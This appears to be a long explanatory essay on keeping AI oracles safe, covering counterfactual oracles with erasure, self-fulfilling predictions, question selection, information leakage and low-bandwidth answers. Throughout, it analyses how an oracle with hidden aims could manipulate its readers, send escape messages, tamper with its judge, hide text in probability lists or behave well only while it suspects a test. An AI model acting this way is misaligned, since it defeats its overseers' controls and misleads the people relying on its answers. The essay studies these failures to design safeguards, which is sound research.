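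The safety argument does not cover misuse by people or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Nor does it cover deliberately engineered training data, hostile questions, interactions between several predictors, or the safety of agents built around a predictor. In the laboratory, honest mistakes may be the most common danger. If no record suggests that compound 613 damages the liver, an honest predictor may recommend it, and a guardrail that relies on the same records will let the answer through.

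### What good predictions leave open

Another criticism is that training data may not determine which policy an oracle learns. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained to predict historical data. None of its training examples show one of its own answers changing an outcome, so several policies would get the same training score and behave differently only after deployment.

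An oracle trained to answer accurately might learn to report honest probabilities for each question and do nothing else. It might instead learn to maximise its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive, and would then benefit from steering people towards asking many easy questions quickly. If it learned to minimise total error, it would benefit from receiving no more questions. It might also want its past predictions to prove correct. If it had predicted that compound 613 would succeed and could later influence the trial, it would try to make the prediction come true.

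A myopic oracle, which optimizes only for the current episode (one run from question to reward), avoids many of these problems. But Rubi and Johannes point out that it could still treat its own choice as evidence of what its copies and later runs will choose. It might then give a slightly worse answer now, even with memory resets, because doing so habitually would help it across all its runs.

They saw some reason for optimism if training uses a proper scoring rule. Under such a reward formula, a forecaster does best by reporting what it expects, and manipulation earns no extra reward during training. Every policy has to estimate the probabilities, but a manipulative one needs further calculations, so training may favour simple honesty. They also found it plausible that myopia arises by default, but nothing in training pushes towards it, and they knew of no way to guarantee it or test for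 it. They thought an oracle that takes no account of any effect of its answers was unlikely to emerge by default. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously several similar motives, which carry different risks.

Scientist AI would avoid the problem if training reached its ideal end point. A predictor that matched the posterior on every question, including questions about the effects of its own answers, would have no room to pursue anything else. Real training covers only a sample of questions and stops short of a perfect match. Two predictors could give the same answers on nearly all of that sample and differ on the few that matter most. Which one training produces depends on what the learning process favours, which C and R represent but do not measure. The o3 experiments suggest that rewarding a model for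 its grader's reaction produces unwanted motives. That supports removing the reward, but the experiments cannot show which motives would develop without it.

### What exists so far

Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for Scientist AI but do not report training a predictor. They specify what converting text into claims must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. The predictor would learn only from converted records, so developers could not start from an existing language model, although they could retrain one as an experiment to compare its safety and accuracy. Later in 2026, Lu and Bengio still described the proposal as a set of design requirements. They would use the predictor alongside access controls, independent verification and monitoring.

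Some of the assumptions can be tested now. Researchers could ask a model whether a claim is true and whether people assert it, then check that the answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations. Højmark and colleagues expect their method to work for traits other than reward-seeking, so it could also test for disinterest. The laboratory could train one copy of its oracle on documents in which the laboratory expands the machine after it names compound 613, and another copy on documents in which the laboratory switches the machine off. If the oracle has no stake in the outcome, both copies should recommend the same compound. Different answers would reveal a preference, but identical answers would be reassuring only about the consequences that the documents described.

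## Rewarding only answers that nobody reads

Scientist AI is meant to have no preferences about what its answers cause. The counterfactual oracle is meant for a system that does pursue reward, and its designers reward it only when nobody has seen the answer, so having its answer read is worth nothing to the oracle. Calculated indifference also makes one event worthless to the oracle, but it requires someone to estimate what that event would be worth.

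### The procedure

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, each episode has five steps:

1. An operator asks for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o, which the software stores out of sight.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure happens. The designers give erasure a small probability ε, such as 1 in 100.
4. If it happens, people never see o. An automated judge waits for the true value of F, compares it with o and pays the reward. The episode then ends.
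5. If it does not happen, the oracle receives a reward of zero and the software shuts it down, which ends the episode. Only then do the operators read o.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes this as switching between a read mode, where the reward is always zero, and a reward mode, where nobody reads the answer. The oracle has to answer before it knows which mode applies, so only the reward mode can affect its choice. The scheme would fail if the oracle could predict the mode. When it knew people would read its answer, every answer would earn zero, and the reward would not favour an accurate answer over a harmful one.

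The shutdown in step 5 must happen before anyone reads the answer. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the design, a reader suggested that an oracle could answer every question with the same escape message and wait for somebody to see it. Armstrong replied that the episode would be over by then, so being released could not increase the oracle's reward. This works only if the oracle's goals don't extend beyond the current episode.

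### Why accuracy pays and escape does not

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The simplest such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². Let μ = E[F | erasure], the value the oracle expects F to take if nobody reads its answer. Its expected score in an erased episode is then

E[−(F − o)² | erasure] = −Var(F | erasure) − (μ − o)².

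The variance term measures how unpredictable F is. The oracle cannot change it, because nobody sees o. The other term is zero when o = μ and negative otherwise, so the oracle does best by reporting μ.

The same holds for a whole family of rules. Take any smooth, strictly convex function g, meaning one whose graph curves upwards everywhere, and set

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

The expected score is the height at μ of the tangent to the graph of g at o. Because g is convex, its graph lies above this tangent everywhere except at o. The expected score is therefore highest when o = μ, where it equals g(μ).

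Both arguments require μ to stay the same whatever the oracle answers, and erasure guarantees this. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram. The answer can influence the actual world, but nothing in the actual world affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

In the escape model, the output e works only if somebody reads it, and by then the oracle has already received a reward of zero. If nobody reads it, e scores badly because it is a poor prediction. But a badly trained oracle could still output e by accident, and with ε at 1 in 100, people would read it 99 times out of 100.

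### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned

0.7 × (its unread profit) + 0.6 × (the prediction).

The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the ones with published predictions, because it had learned to predict what each company would earn if nobody saw the prediction. Companies earn a different amount when the prediction is published.

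For the company with an unread profit of 6, the trained oracle predicts 6. The operators publish the prediction, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The prediction is too low by 1.8, or 30% of the unread profit, and the same percentage applies to every company. If the questions cover all 26 companies equally, the mean squared error after publication settles at about 19, or a typical error of 4.4.

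Publishing 7.8 instead would not help, because the company would earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. A published prediction p comes true only if p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5.

The experiment shows which question a counterfactual oracle answers. It does not test whether the design prevents manipulation, because such a small network had no model of its readers and no means of escape.

### Self-fulfilling answers

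The prediction of 10.5 is self-fulfilling because announcing it makes it come true. Researchers study such effects under the name performative prediction. Announcing a prediction can also make it false. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), so many drivers follow a forecast of the fastest route that the route becomes congested.

If the designers rewarded the oracle for accuracy after publication, it would learn to answer 10.5. The forecast would be exactly right, and the company would do better than if nobody had asked. This may look like an improvement on the counterfactual answer in this example, where only one answer comes true when announced. But when several answers would come true if announced, the oracle's choice among them helps decide what happens.

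Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast. If the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three announcements come true exactly. The table compares them with the announcement that a run is certain.

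| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI would be honest in reporting either 10% or 90%, but its choice largely decides whether the bank survives. The squared error gives it no reason to prefer that the bank survive. The last row has the best score because its announcement, though slightly false, makes the run nearly certain and therefore easy to predict. An AI that aimed only for accuracy would announce that a run was certain, and the announcement would largely cause it.

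Choosing a different scoring rule solves the problem only in special cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule (one under which only honest forecasts get the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the outcome), there are situations where the best-scoring answer is not self-fulfilling, even if exactly one self-fulfilling answer exists. If a question has two outcomes and the forecast's effect on them is limited, designers can find a rule that keeps the best-scoring answer as close as they like to the resulting probabilities, but they can't do this for questions with more than two outcomes.

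Some questions have no self-consistent answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified epidemic as an example. Officials order social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast therefore prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it, so every forecast turns out wrong.

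A counterfactual oracle could still answer in this case. If officials would do nothing without a forecast, a large outbreak would follow, so the oracle predicts one. The officials read the forecast, order distancing and prevent the outbreak. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks want this kind of prediction, one that prevents itself from coming true.

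### Reporting a set of values

Bengio and colleagues handle the problem differently in Scientist AI. Their predictor, Q, estimates what would happen if the system published a given number. Before the surrounding software releases a probability q for a statement y in a context x, it checks that

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

The "do" means that the system sets the published answer to q. The condition holds if Q still gives the same probability after allowing for the effect of publication. If several numbers pass, the software chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. If none passes, it can release a number that comes close. This keeps the choice out of the predictor and makes it visible, but does not eliminate it.

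Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, tries to eliminate the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling answers. Suppose a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9 would make that probability correct. Announcing 0.8 would too, but it is unstable, because a slightly different number would push the company's chances towards 0.1 or 0.9. An oracle that picks one of the three is therefore deciding something about the founder's future, and her question gives it no basis for that decision.

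Heitzig's oracle would instead report a set of probabilities, C. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces C, and let f(∅) be the probability if it declines to answer. An obvious requirement is that f(C) should lie in C, but this is too weak. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet it, so the oracle would still have to choose, and the full range from 0 to 1 meets it without telling the founder anything. Heitzig therefore requires

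C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Here C′ is any narrower set that a reader might extract from C and act on. C must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from the reader's choice of C′. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such C exists. The oracle reports that set, so it has no choice about what to answer. If announcements don't affect the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

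The software finds the set by starting with the empty set, adding the probability that would follow from announcing that set, and repeating this for every subset of the probabilities it has collected. In Heitzig's worked version, the start-up has a 0.4 chance if the oracle declines to answer. That is below the threshold of 0.8, so the process moves down towards 0.1. The final set covers the values from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points above that range, but leaves out 0.8 and 0.9.

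A simpler version allows only intervals. Its answer runs from the no-answer value to the self-fulfilling value that repeated asking would reach, provided that higher announcements never lower the chance of success and that the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions to the single numbers in it. With Heitzig's formula for single numbers, announcing 0.40 leads to a 0.31 chance of success, announcing 0.31 leads to 0.23, and so on down to 0.10, so the founder would hear "0.1 to 0.4".

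Another variant includes every self-fulfilling value from the start. It returns 0.1 to 0.9, which treats all three values evenly but gives the founder little information. Heitzig leaves open which variant is better. Someone still has to choose, but they can choose in advance for all questions at once, which leaves a capable system much less room for influence.

The estimates of f are a greater weakness. The set depends on how people would react to many different announcements, and the oracle makes only one of them. A system that gave wrong estimates for the others, by accident or on purpose, could shift the reported set, and no outcome would expose the error. Heitzig lists this estimation problem as an open question. The method therefore would not make a predictor disinterested, though it suits one that already is.

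### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig also objects to counterfactual questions in general. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the condition "assuming nobody reads this" is false, and already knew it would be when asking. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the oracle has described a situation that differs from the real one. With the 26 companies, for example, an investor who hears 6 will see a profit of 7.8, and 10.5 would have been the better forecast.

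The best reply is to ask what would happen under each possible action. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecast stops influencing its own correctness if it is conditional on whatever the influence passes through. In the epidemic, the oracle could forecast a large outbreak without distancing and a small one with it, and both forecasts would be right whether or not anyone read them. If an answer affects the outcome only through the action people take, each action would lead to the same outcome whether or not the answer is read.

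Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail even for conditional forecasts, because the forecast still influences which action people take and therefore which part of it gets tested. Erasure removes that influence, since the officials in an erased episode decide without seeing the forecast. But the officials would need to take each action at least occasionally in erased episodes, or the oracle would have no reason to forecast that action's results accurately.

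This reply does not help the founder much, because she cannot pick her confidence or her investors' mood from a list of actions. A counterfactual oracle would tell her the chance of success if she had no answer to read, and she would have to guess how reading the answer changes that chance. Heitzig is right that the design cannot directly answer questions of this kind.

But the objection is about usefulness and doesn't weaken the safety argument. Heitzig assumes a predictor trained only for accuracy, while Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a system that would manipulate its readers if doing so increased its reward. If the system would manipulate its readers, a forecast that is off by the effect of their reaction is better than one the system chose for the reaction it would produce.

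### How the incentive can return

The safety argument assumes that nothing can influence the automated judge. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) explains how the design would work in machine learning. The software stores the answer in isolation, records the true value independently, and then computes the distance between the two. Dai at first argued that such a simple judge makes cheating impossible. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the judge is still a physical machine that processes the oracle's output, and that making it hard to hack raises the same problems as boxing. Dai withdrew the claim that cheating was impossible, but considered the risk much smaller than with a judge that sees the answer before recording the true value.

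A program that subtracts one number from another is about as easy to verify as software can be, but the source of the true value is harder to protect. Dai warns that an oracle might expect a hostile person or AI to gain control of the reward signal, and might then give answers that benefit that person or AI. This danger grows the longer the judge has to wait for the true value, so it is greater for a medical trial lasting years than for next week's share price.

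Operators can also defeat the scheme by asking again. Suppose an erasure hides the oracle's prediction for the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read a prediction, and the operators ask a second oracle the same question. They will probably read the second answer. If it is 6, the company earns 7.8. A first oracle that predicts this will answer about 7.8, because that is now the profit it predicts after an erasure. If the operators always keep asking until they get an answer, every oracle in the chain can predict that a later answer will be read. The predictions then move towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer that the design was meant to avoid. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid operators to repeat a question after an erasure.

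A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested making the oracle assume that all its future answers will also go unread. Armstrong was doubtful, because the oracle would then base all its answers on an odd situation. If ε, the chance of an erasure, is 1 in 100, three erasures in a row happen once in a million times, and by then the operators might be frustrated enough to behave strangely. He preferred to make erasures rarer.

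The same problem can arise even when nobody is impatient. Another commenter on Dai's post pointed out that several groups might run counterfactual oracles on the same market. When one group's answer is erased, people can still read the others, so the oracles learn from each other's influence. To prevent this, the groups would have to share a single random draw.

Finally, training may produce a goal that differs from the reward, which is the underspecification that Rubi and Johannes describe. Random erasure reduces this problem in one respect. An oracle that had learned to predict what happens when its answers are published would answer 10.5 for the company in the example. In an erased episode, the judge would compare this with 6, and training would correct the oracle. Training on historical data could not make this correction.

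Dai notes that a model might still learn to minimise the distance that the judge records rather than the actual distance, and would then tamper with the judge if it found a way. A model might also learn to optimise for later episodes, in which case escaping now could improve its results in them. Commenters on Dai's post disagreed about how likely this is. The usual training method adjusts a model to reduce its error in the current episode, which doesn't reward planning further ahead. Methods that keep or discard whole models according to their long-run success would reward it. One commenter thought that models with longer horizons might arise anyway, because they are more natural for training to find.

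### Asking about the 1,024 compounds

The laboratory cannot simply ask whether compound 613 will work. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a question about a medical treatment is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The laboratory also must not use the hidden answer to choose what it tests, because the answer would then affect the world.

One solution is to ask the oracle for every compound's probability of success. If an erasure happens, the laboratory picks a compound at random and runs the trial, and the judge scores the oracle's forecast for that compound. Since the oracle cannot influence the pick, it does best by giving its honest estimate for all 1,024. If no erasure happens, the director reads the list and tests the most promising compound.

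This scheme wastes trials and produces little feedback. With one trial a year and ε at 1 in 10, the laboratory would test a random compound one year in ten and score one forecast per decade on average. Lowering ε to 1 in 100 would waste fewer trials, but scored forecasts would then be a century apart on average, which is too little feedback for any oracle to learn from.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a way to avoid the waiting. Erasures happen only in the planning world, a model that the system uses to choose its answers. The laboratory would never lose an answer, but it would also never check the answers in real trials where nobody reads them, so the design would depend entirely on the model's accuracy.

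The laboratory could instead ask about a quicker test, such as an overnight one on cells. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions in one episode, with the scores added together, so the laboratory could score all 1,024 forecasts in a single erased night of testing. The director would then learn which compounds do well on cells, but that is a weaker guide to what they do in patients.

The director might prefer a single name to a long list, and could ask which compound will come top in the cell test and with what probability. The oracle names a compound and states a probability o. Squared error would fail badly as a scoring rule here, because the oracle now chooses which event the judge scores it on. It could name a compound with no chance of coming top, state a probability of zero and earn a perfect score.

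Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this by requiring g to be an increasing function. With g(o) = o², the score is 2o − o² if the named compound comes top and −o² if it does not. If the compound has probability p of coming top, the oracle does best by stating o = p, which gives an average score of p². A compound with a 30% chance therefore scores 0.09 on average and one with a 20% chance scores 0.04, so the oracle names the compound most likely to come top.

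Publication can still change the result of a full trial, for example by attracting investors. The director's choice remains sound if the best answer is still the best after publication, and whether it is depends on the question.

If the oracle had learned a goal other than its reward, it could use the full list to pursue that goal. A list of 1,024 probabilities written as whole percentages can carry about 6,800 bits, enough to encode a long paragraph of text.

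## Choosing what to ask and what to reveal

Operators can limit an oracle's range of possible answers by choosing what to ask, a safeguard that requires no change to its hardware or training. For example, asking which of 1,024 compounds to test leaves it far fewer possible answers than asking for a plan to end a disease.

### Predictions and problems

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished between predictions ("what would happen if we did this?") and problems ("how can we achieve that?"). Someone who requests a prediction has already chosen an action, and the oracle reports the consequences. When given a problem, the oracle chooses the action itself, often from more options than any person could review. An oracle with a hidden aim can look for a solution that satisfies the asker and also serves that aim. For example, if asked how to cure a disease, it might propose a treatment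 that works but requires every hospital to install a copy of the oracle.

Operators can turn a problem into a set of predictions by listing the options themselves and asking the oracle about each one. The oracle then cannot propose anything they didn't list, but it can still steer their choice. If they ask about 1,024 compounds, for example, false forecasts for 1,023 of them would leave only one attractive candidate.

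The 2012 proposal was to choose problems whose answers are narrow, checkable, understandable and reversible in use. The design of a bulldozer meets these criteria, a plan to reorganise the world economy does not, and Compound 613 falls in between.

| Test | Bulldozer design | Compound 613 | Reorganised world economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One machine | One treatment for one disease | Almost everyone's work and income |
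| Checkable | Engineers build one and drive it round a field | A trial that takes years | Only by carrying out the plan |
| Understandable | Engineers can see what each part does | Chemists may not know why it works | Nobody could follow all of it |
| Reversible | The owner scraps it | The laboratory can stop, but an injured patient may not recover | The old arrangements may be gone |

The tests apply to one answer at a time, so they can miss the combined effect of a long series of narrow answers, which can lead a laboratory to an outcome its director would never have agreed to. They can also miss problems that appear later. A bulldozer is no longer easy to withdraw once every construction firm has bought it, and a test drive around a field would not reveal a flaw that appears only after ten years.

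Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set a stricter rule, under which a question is safe if people could find the answer without the oracle. A scientist might have two equally promising cures, each needing three years of work, and ask which to try first. A bad answer delays the cure by three years but does not prevent it. The rule works when there are few options. The laboratory could also test all 1,024 compounds without the oracle, but at one a year that would take a millennium, so in practice the oracle would decide which medicine today's patients get. Few of the questions that would justify building a superintelligence fit the rule.

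### Answers that stay right when people read them

A different test concerns the effect of the answer itself. For oracles whose answers people always read, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose correct answer does not depend on anyone knowing it. Failing that, the question should at least be "top answer preserving", which they define as

argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)].

Here o is the oracle's output, ∅ is a blank answer, and R(o′) is the reward for answer o′. The left side is the best answer if the oracle's output is blank, and the right side is the best answer if it is not blank. The condition holds when the two are the same.

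Suppose the oracle earns a reward if the compound it names passes its trial. Without a recommendation, compound 613 would have a 30% chance of passing and compound 88 a 25% chance. If a recommendation attracts investors and adds 10 percentage points to either compound's chance, the chances become 40% and 35%, and 613 is still the best answer. But if a recommendation would raise 88 to 45% and 613 only to 32%, the oracle will name 88. The worst questions are those where announcing an unlikely outcome makes it likely, as with the bank run. Operators need a fair idea of how people will react before they can tell which kind of question they have.

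Some answers are hard to score. If the director funds only the research project that the oracle recommends, the director learns little about whether another project would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project drawn at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice performed. People can judge the difference subjectively, which greatly widens the range of questions the oracle can be asked. But this makes human approval the reward again, so the oracle gains from impressing the judges.

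### A contest for safe questions

In a 2019 forum post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful. Entrants could write questions for a counterfactual oracle or a low-bandwidth one.

Wei Dai proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. After an erasure, a program would compare the predicted posts with the ones that readers had rated highest. Researchers would get their own future work early, as text that people would have written anyway. Dai won the prize for this design, and *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) describes the best entries of this type as ways to learn what people would have achieved had they done the work. The weak point is the program that compares texts, which is far more complicated than one that subtracts two numbers. Dai acknowledged that the oracle's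 output might attack it. Another entrant asked what would happen if a different AI had written some of the future posts to manipulate readers, and Dai suggested using a private forum.

One of the two winning ideas for the low-bandwidth oracle came from a user called William_S. In this proposal, people list possible criticisms of a plan for building safe AI, and the oracle picks the one most worth pursuing. The people then spend equal time on that criticism and a random one, and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. The oracle only directs their attention, and they do the thinking themselves. An oracle with a hidden aim could still pass over a fatal flaw and choose a lesser one that is usually more useful to pursue than a random criticism.

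Dai also entered a much broader question, in which the oracle picks the action with the best consequences from a list and people later judge the results. A commenter pointed out that if a hostile AI were about to arise and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle would get a higher reward by recommending a different action that let the hostile AI win and give the oracle the maximum reward.

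A user called cousin_it submitted the most instructive entry and found a flaw in it. The operator would promise that, if the oracle's answer stayed hidden, they would spend a week watching events and then write the most useful possible message to their past self. The oracle would predict that message. But during that week the operator might consult another oracle, receive a prediction of a message from a week later, and pass it on. Such a chain could reach decades ahead. If a hostile AI eventually arose in the world where the first answer stayed hidden, it could write the message that arrived in the present, even though every oracle in the chain was predicting honestly.

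In the discussion, cousin_it accepted a partial remedy. After an erasure, operators break the chain by not using any oracle for the period the erased prediction would have covered. A hostile AI that arose during that period could still send a message back one step, but only if it chose to spend effort influencing a world other than its own.

### Fixed lists and single subjects

Operators could publish all their questions before they switch the oracle on. Outsiders could then object to a dangerous question, and the owners could not quietly add one that served only themselves. A fixed list also prevents the oracle from using one answer to shape the next question. But the director could not ask about anything learned later, such as why compound 613 failed.

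Operators could also confine the oracle to one technical subject, such as chemistry. Asking only chemistry questions is easy, but it does not limit what the system knows or considers while it answers. A stronger safeguard would be to train the system on chemistry alone, so that it knew little about the people it might try to manipulate.

It is hard to verify that this has worked. Chemistry papers name their authors, thank their funders and describe accidents, so even a strict selection contains traces of human life. Language models can also infer facts that are missing from their training data. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. In a related test in *Out-of-Context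 Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about invented chatbots and later used them to work out which chatbot had produced a sample of text. A smaller version of the model showed no sign of this ability. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but the difference is worrying because a filter that keeps a fact from today's model may not keep it from a more capable one.

Examiners could quiz the finished system on forbidden subjects. A wrong answer would mean that the system either lacked the knowledge or was hiding it.

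### What a question gives away

Even an oracle that began with no knowledge of its gatekeepers would learn about them from their questions. The list of 1,024 compounds shows which disease the laboratory studies and what its chemists can make. The request for a single name suggests that the laboratory can afford only one trial.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks limits on input below memory resets and simulated worlds, because nobody can measure how much a question reveals. The amount depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a question came from a particular laboratory, and knows that this laboratory is 500 times as likely as the others to phrase it that way. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to about 1 in 3. For a reader who does not recognise the phrasing, it stays at 1 in 1,000. To know what an oracle could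 infer, the director would need to know everything the oracle knows about how phrasing varies.

Armstrong made the point in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. An ideal reasoner would favour explanations that a short program can generate. Nobody can compute these preferences exactly, but a superintelligence would approximate them better than its operators could. Except in certain closed situations, the operators would therefore make "errors we couldn't even know we had committed".

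Leaving a fact out is a poor way to hide it, even from present AI systems. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, gave AI assistants private information about invented users and had them write routine messages, such as hotel bookings. A second model read each message and guessed the user's secret. When instructed to protect privacy, three leading models stated the secret in under 1% of cases. But in 16% to 25% of cases, after the researchers subtracted the rate for users without the secret, at least one of five messages allowed the second model to name it within three guesses. For example, a request for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies suggests diabetes.

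Writing can also identify its author. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an AI agent that identified pseudonymous users of the technology forum Hacker News with high precision from their profiles and conversations. The agent had internet access, which a confined oracle would lack. But their second method needs only two collections of text to match. The director's questions would be one collection, and an oracle trained on public writing may already have learned the other.

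### Simulated worlds

Operators could supply false information instead of withholding information. Armstrong's paper mentions "fake levels of reality", in which virtual machines run inside other virtual machines. A system that breaks out of one finds itself in another and can't be sure it has reached the real world. Operators could also place the system in an invented environment with its own history and even its own physics.

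This suits abstract technical questions. A theorem's proof is the same in every world, so operators can ask for it without revealing anything true about ours. They could perhaps disguise the 1,024 compounds as mathematical networks and ask which one best fits a given pattern, but a system that knew some chemistry might still recognise the networks as molecules.

The method fails for questions about people. To predict how patients will respond to compound 613, or how investors will respond to its announcement, the oracle needs accurate facts about human bodies and behaviour. Its predictions will be wrong if the simulated people are unrealistic, but if they are realistic, the oracle learns what it would need to manipulate real people. Armstrong therefore recommended fake worlds only for highly technical systems that answer highly technical questions.

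Doubt about what is real might deter a system from trying to escape. It also makes good behaviour harder to interpret, because a system that suspects it is being tested may behave well until it is convinced the test is over.

### When a true answer does harm

An oracle could be honest, have no hidden aims, and still give an answer that hurts people. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Detailed data can be hazardous, such as a ranking of compounds by toxicity. An idea can be hazardous too, because a skilled attacker may only need to know that something is possible, and a one-word answer can reveal that. Drawing attention to a particular danger can also add risk, because attackers have a huge number of methods to choose from and benefit from learning which are the most effective.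 A published list of questions that the oracle must never answer could therefore help them choose.

Perhaps a sufficiently clever oracle could find advice that helps only the well-intentioned. Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 how to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they asked what strategies a hostile coworker might use against them, it supplied a list. To find out whether cleverer advice could avoid the problem, they modelled an attacker and a defender in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, with an AI that advises them. They proved that three conditions cannot all hold:

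1. **Maximal helpfulness.** In every game, the AI gives the defender enough information to compute her best strategy.
2. **Non-maximal harmfulness.** In at least one game, the attacker does not get enough information to compute his.
3. **No situational awareness.** The AI cannot tell who is asking, and both sides receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

A small game shows why. An attacker chooses one of two doors and a defender guards one. If he attacks an unguarded door, she loses 3 at the first door and 1 at the second. Her best strategy is to guard the first door three-quarters of the time, which makes her expected loss 3/4 whichever door he attacks. If the AI announces this strategy, the attacker learns that both doors are worth considering. He then needs only to find the probability q of attacking the first door that makes her expected loss the same whichever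 door she guards. That requires 1 − q = 3q, so q = 1/4.

The AI can advise the defender in private, advise everyone, or say nothing. In a game with only two doors, the attacker needs no help finding his strategy. In a very large game, the slow part is working out which options matter, and the defender's strategy reveals this. The attacker then has to solve a set of linear equations. The theorem assumes he can solve these, along with anything the defender can solve. If the attacker could not find his strategy without help, any two of the conditions are compatible.

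Mattsson and colleagues also consider players who lack information instead of computing power. A treasure lies at one of two places with equal probability, and each player searches one. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2.

- Without advice, both players guess, and each gets 1/2 on average.
- If the AI tells only the defender, she always picks the right place. The attacker joins her half the time, so she gets ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4.
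- If the AI tells both, they go to the same place and each gets 1/2.

Public advice therefore doesn't help the defender here, although private advice would. In other games, revealing information selectively works better. One such game has four equally likely states. Knowing the state guarantees the defender a win in two of them and the attacker a win in the other two. Always revealing the state gives her an average of 1/2. Revealing it only when it helps her, and otherwise giving the same uninformative message, raises her average to 3/4 without helping the attacker exploit the states that favour him. Finding the best policy of this kind can be computationally very hard.

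Selective silence can also backfire when the game is not zero-sum. In one example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. Without an AI, he chooses a minor attack, which leaves her with a payoff of 2. If an AI can publicly prove her strength, it will do so when she is strong, and the attacker will stay away, giving her 3. But when the AI says nothing, he concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves her with −10. Her average payoff falls to −3.5. She would keep the original payoff of 2 if the AI could commit in advance never to discuss her strength. A list of permitted questions, published before anyone knows the answers, could provide that commitment if outsiders trusted the operators to keep to it.

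The main theorem assumes that the conflict is zero-sum and happens once, that the AI has unlimited computing power, and that the attacker is at least as capable as the defender. It rules out full help in every game but does not measure how much partial help would benefit each side. Developers could give deliberately imperfect advice, though Mattsson and colleagues expect competition to discourage it.

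The third condition is the easiest to change. If only the director reads the oracle's answers, the advice is private until the laboratory publishes it. An oracle with many users could encrypt its answers so that only known defenders can read them, admit only vetted people, or ask follow-up questions that a real defender could easily answer. But an attacker can invent a history or behave well for months, and will have reason to do so whenever the advice is worth more than the effort of pretending.

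## Restricting the length and form of answers

Even when a question is well chosen, an oracle that answers in free text could include persuasion or a plan that nobody requested. The low-bandwidth oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed alongside the counterfactual oracle, must instead pick its answer from a short list that people wrote beforehand.

### A list, an episode and a shutdown

The operators first draw up a list of permitted answers, leaving out any that might lead to escape. The oracle picks one answer, people read it and act on it, and the operators wait to see how well the choice turns out. They then give the oracle its reward, which ends the episode, and shut the oracle down before anyone asks another question.

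An oracle restricted to a list of answers can get more reward by influencing people, because they always read its answer. The counterfactual oracle cannot do this. The restricted oracle's safety depends on which answers are on the list. In the escape model, the output e still offers the highest reward, but the oracle cannot select it. Operators can inspect every answer on the list, or they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

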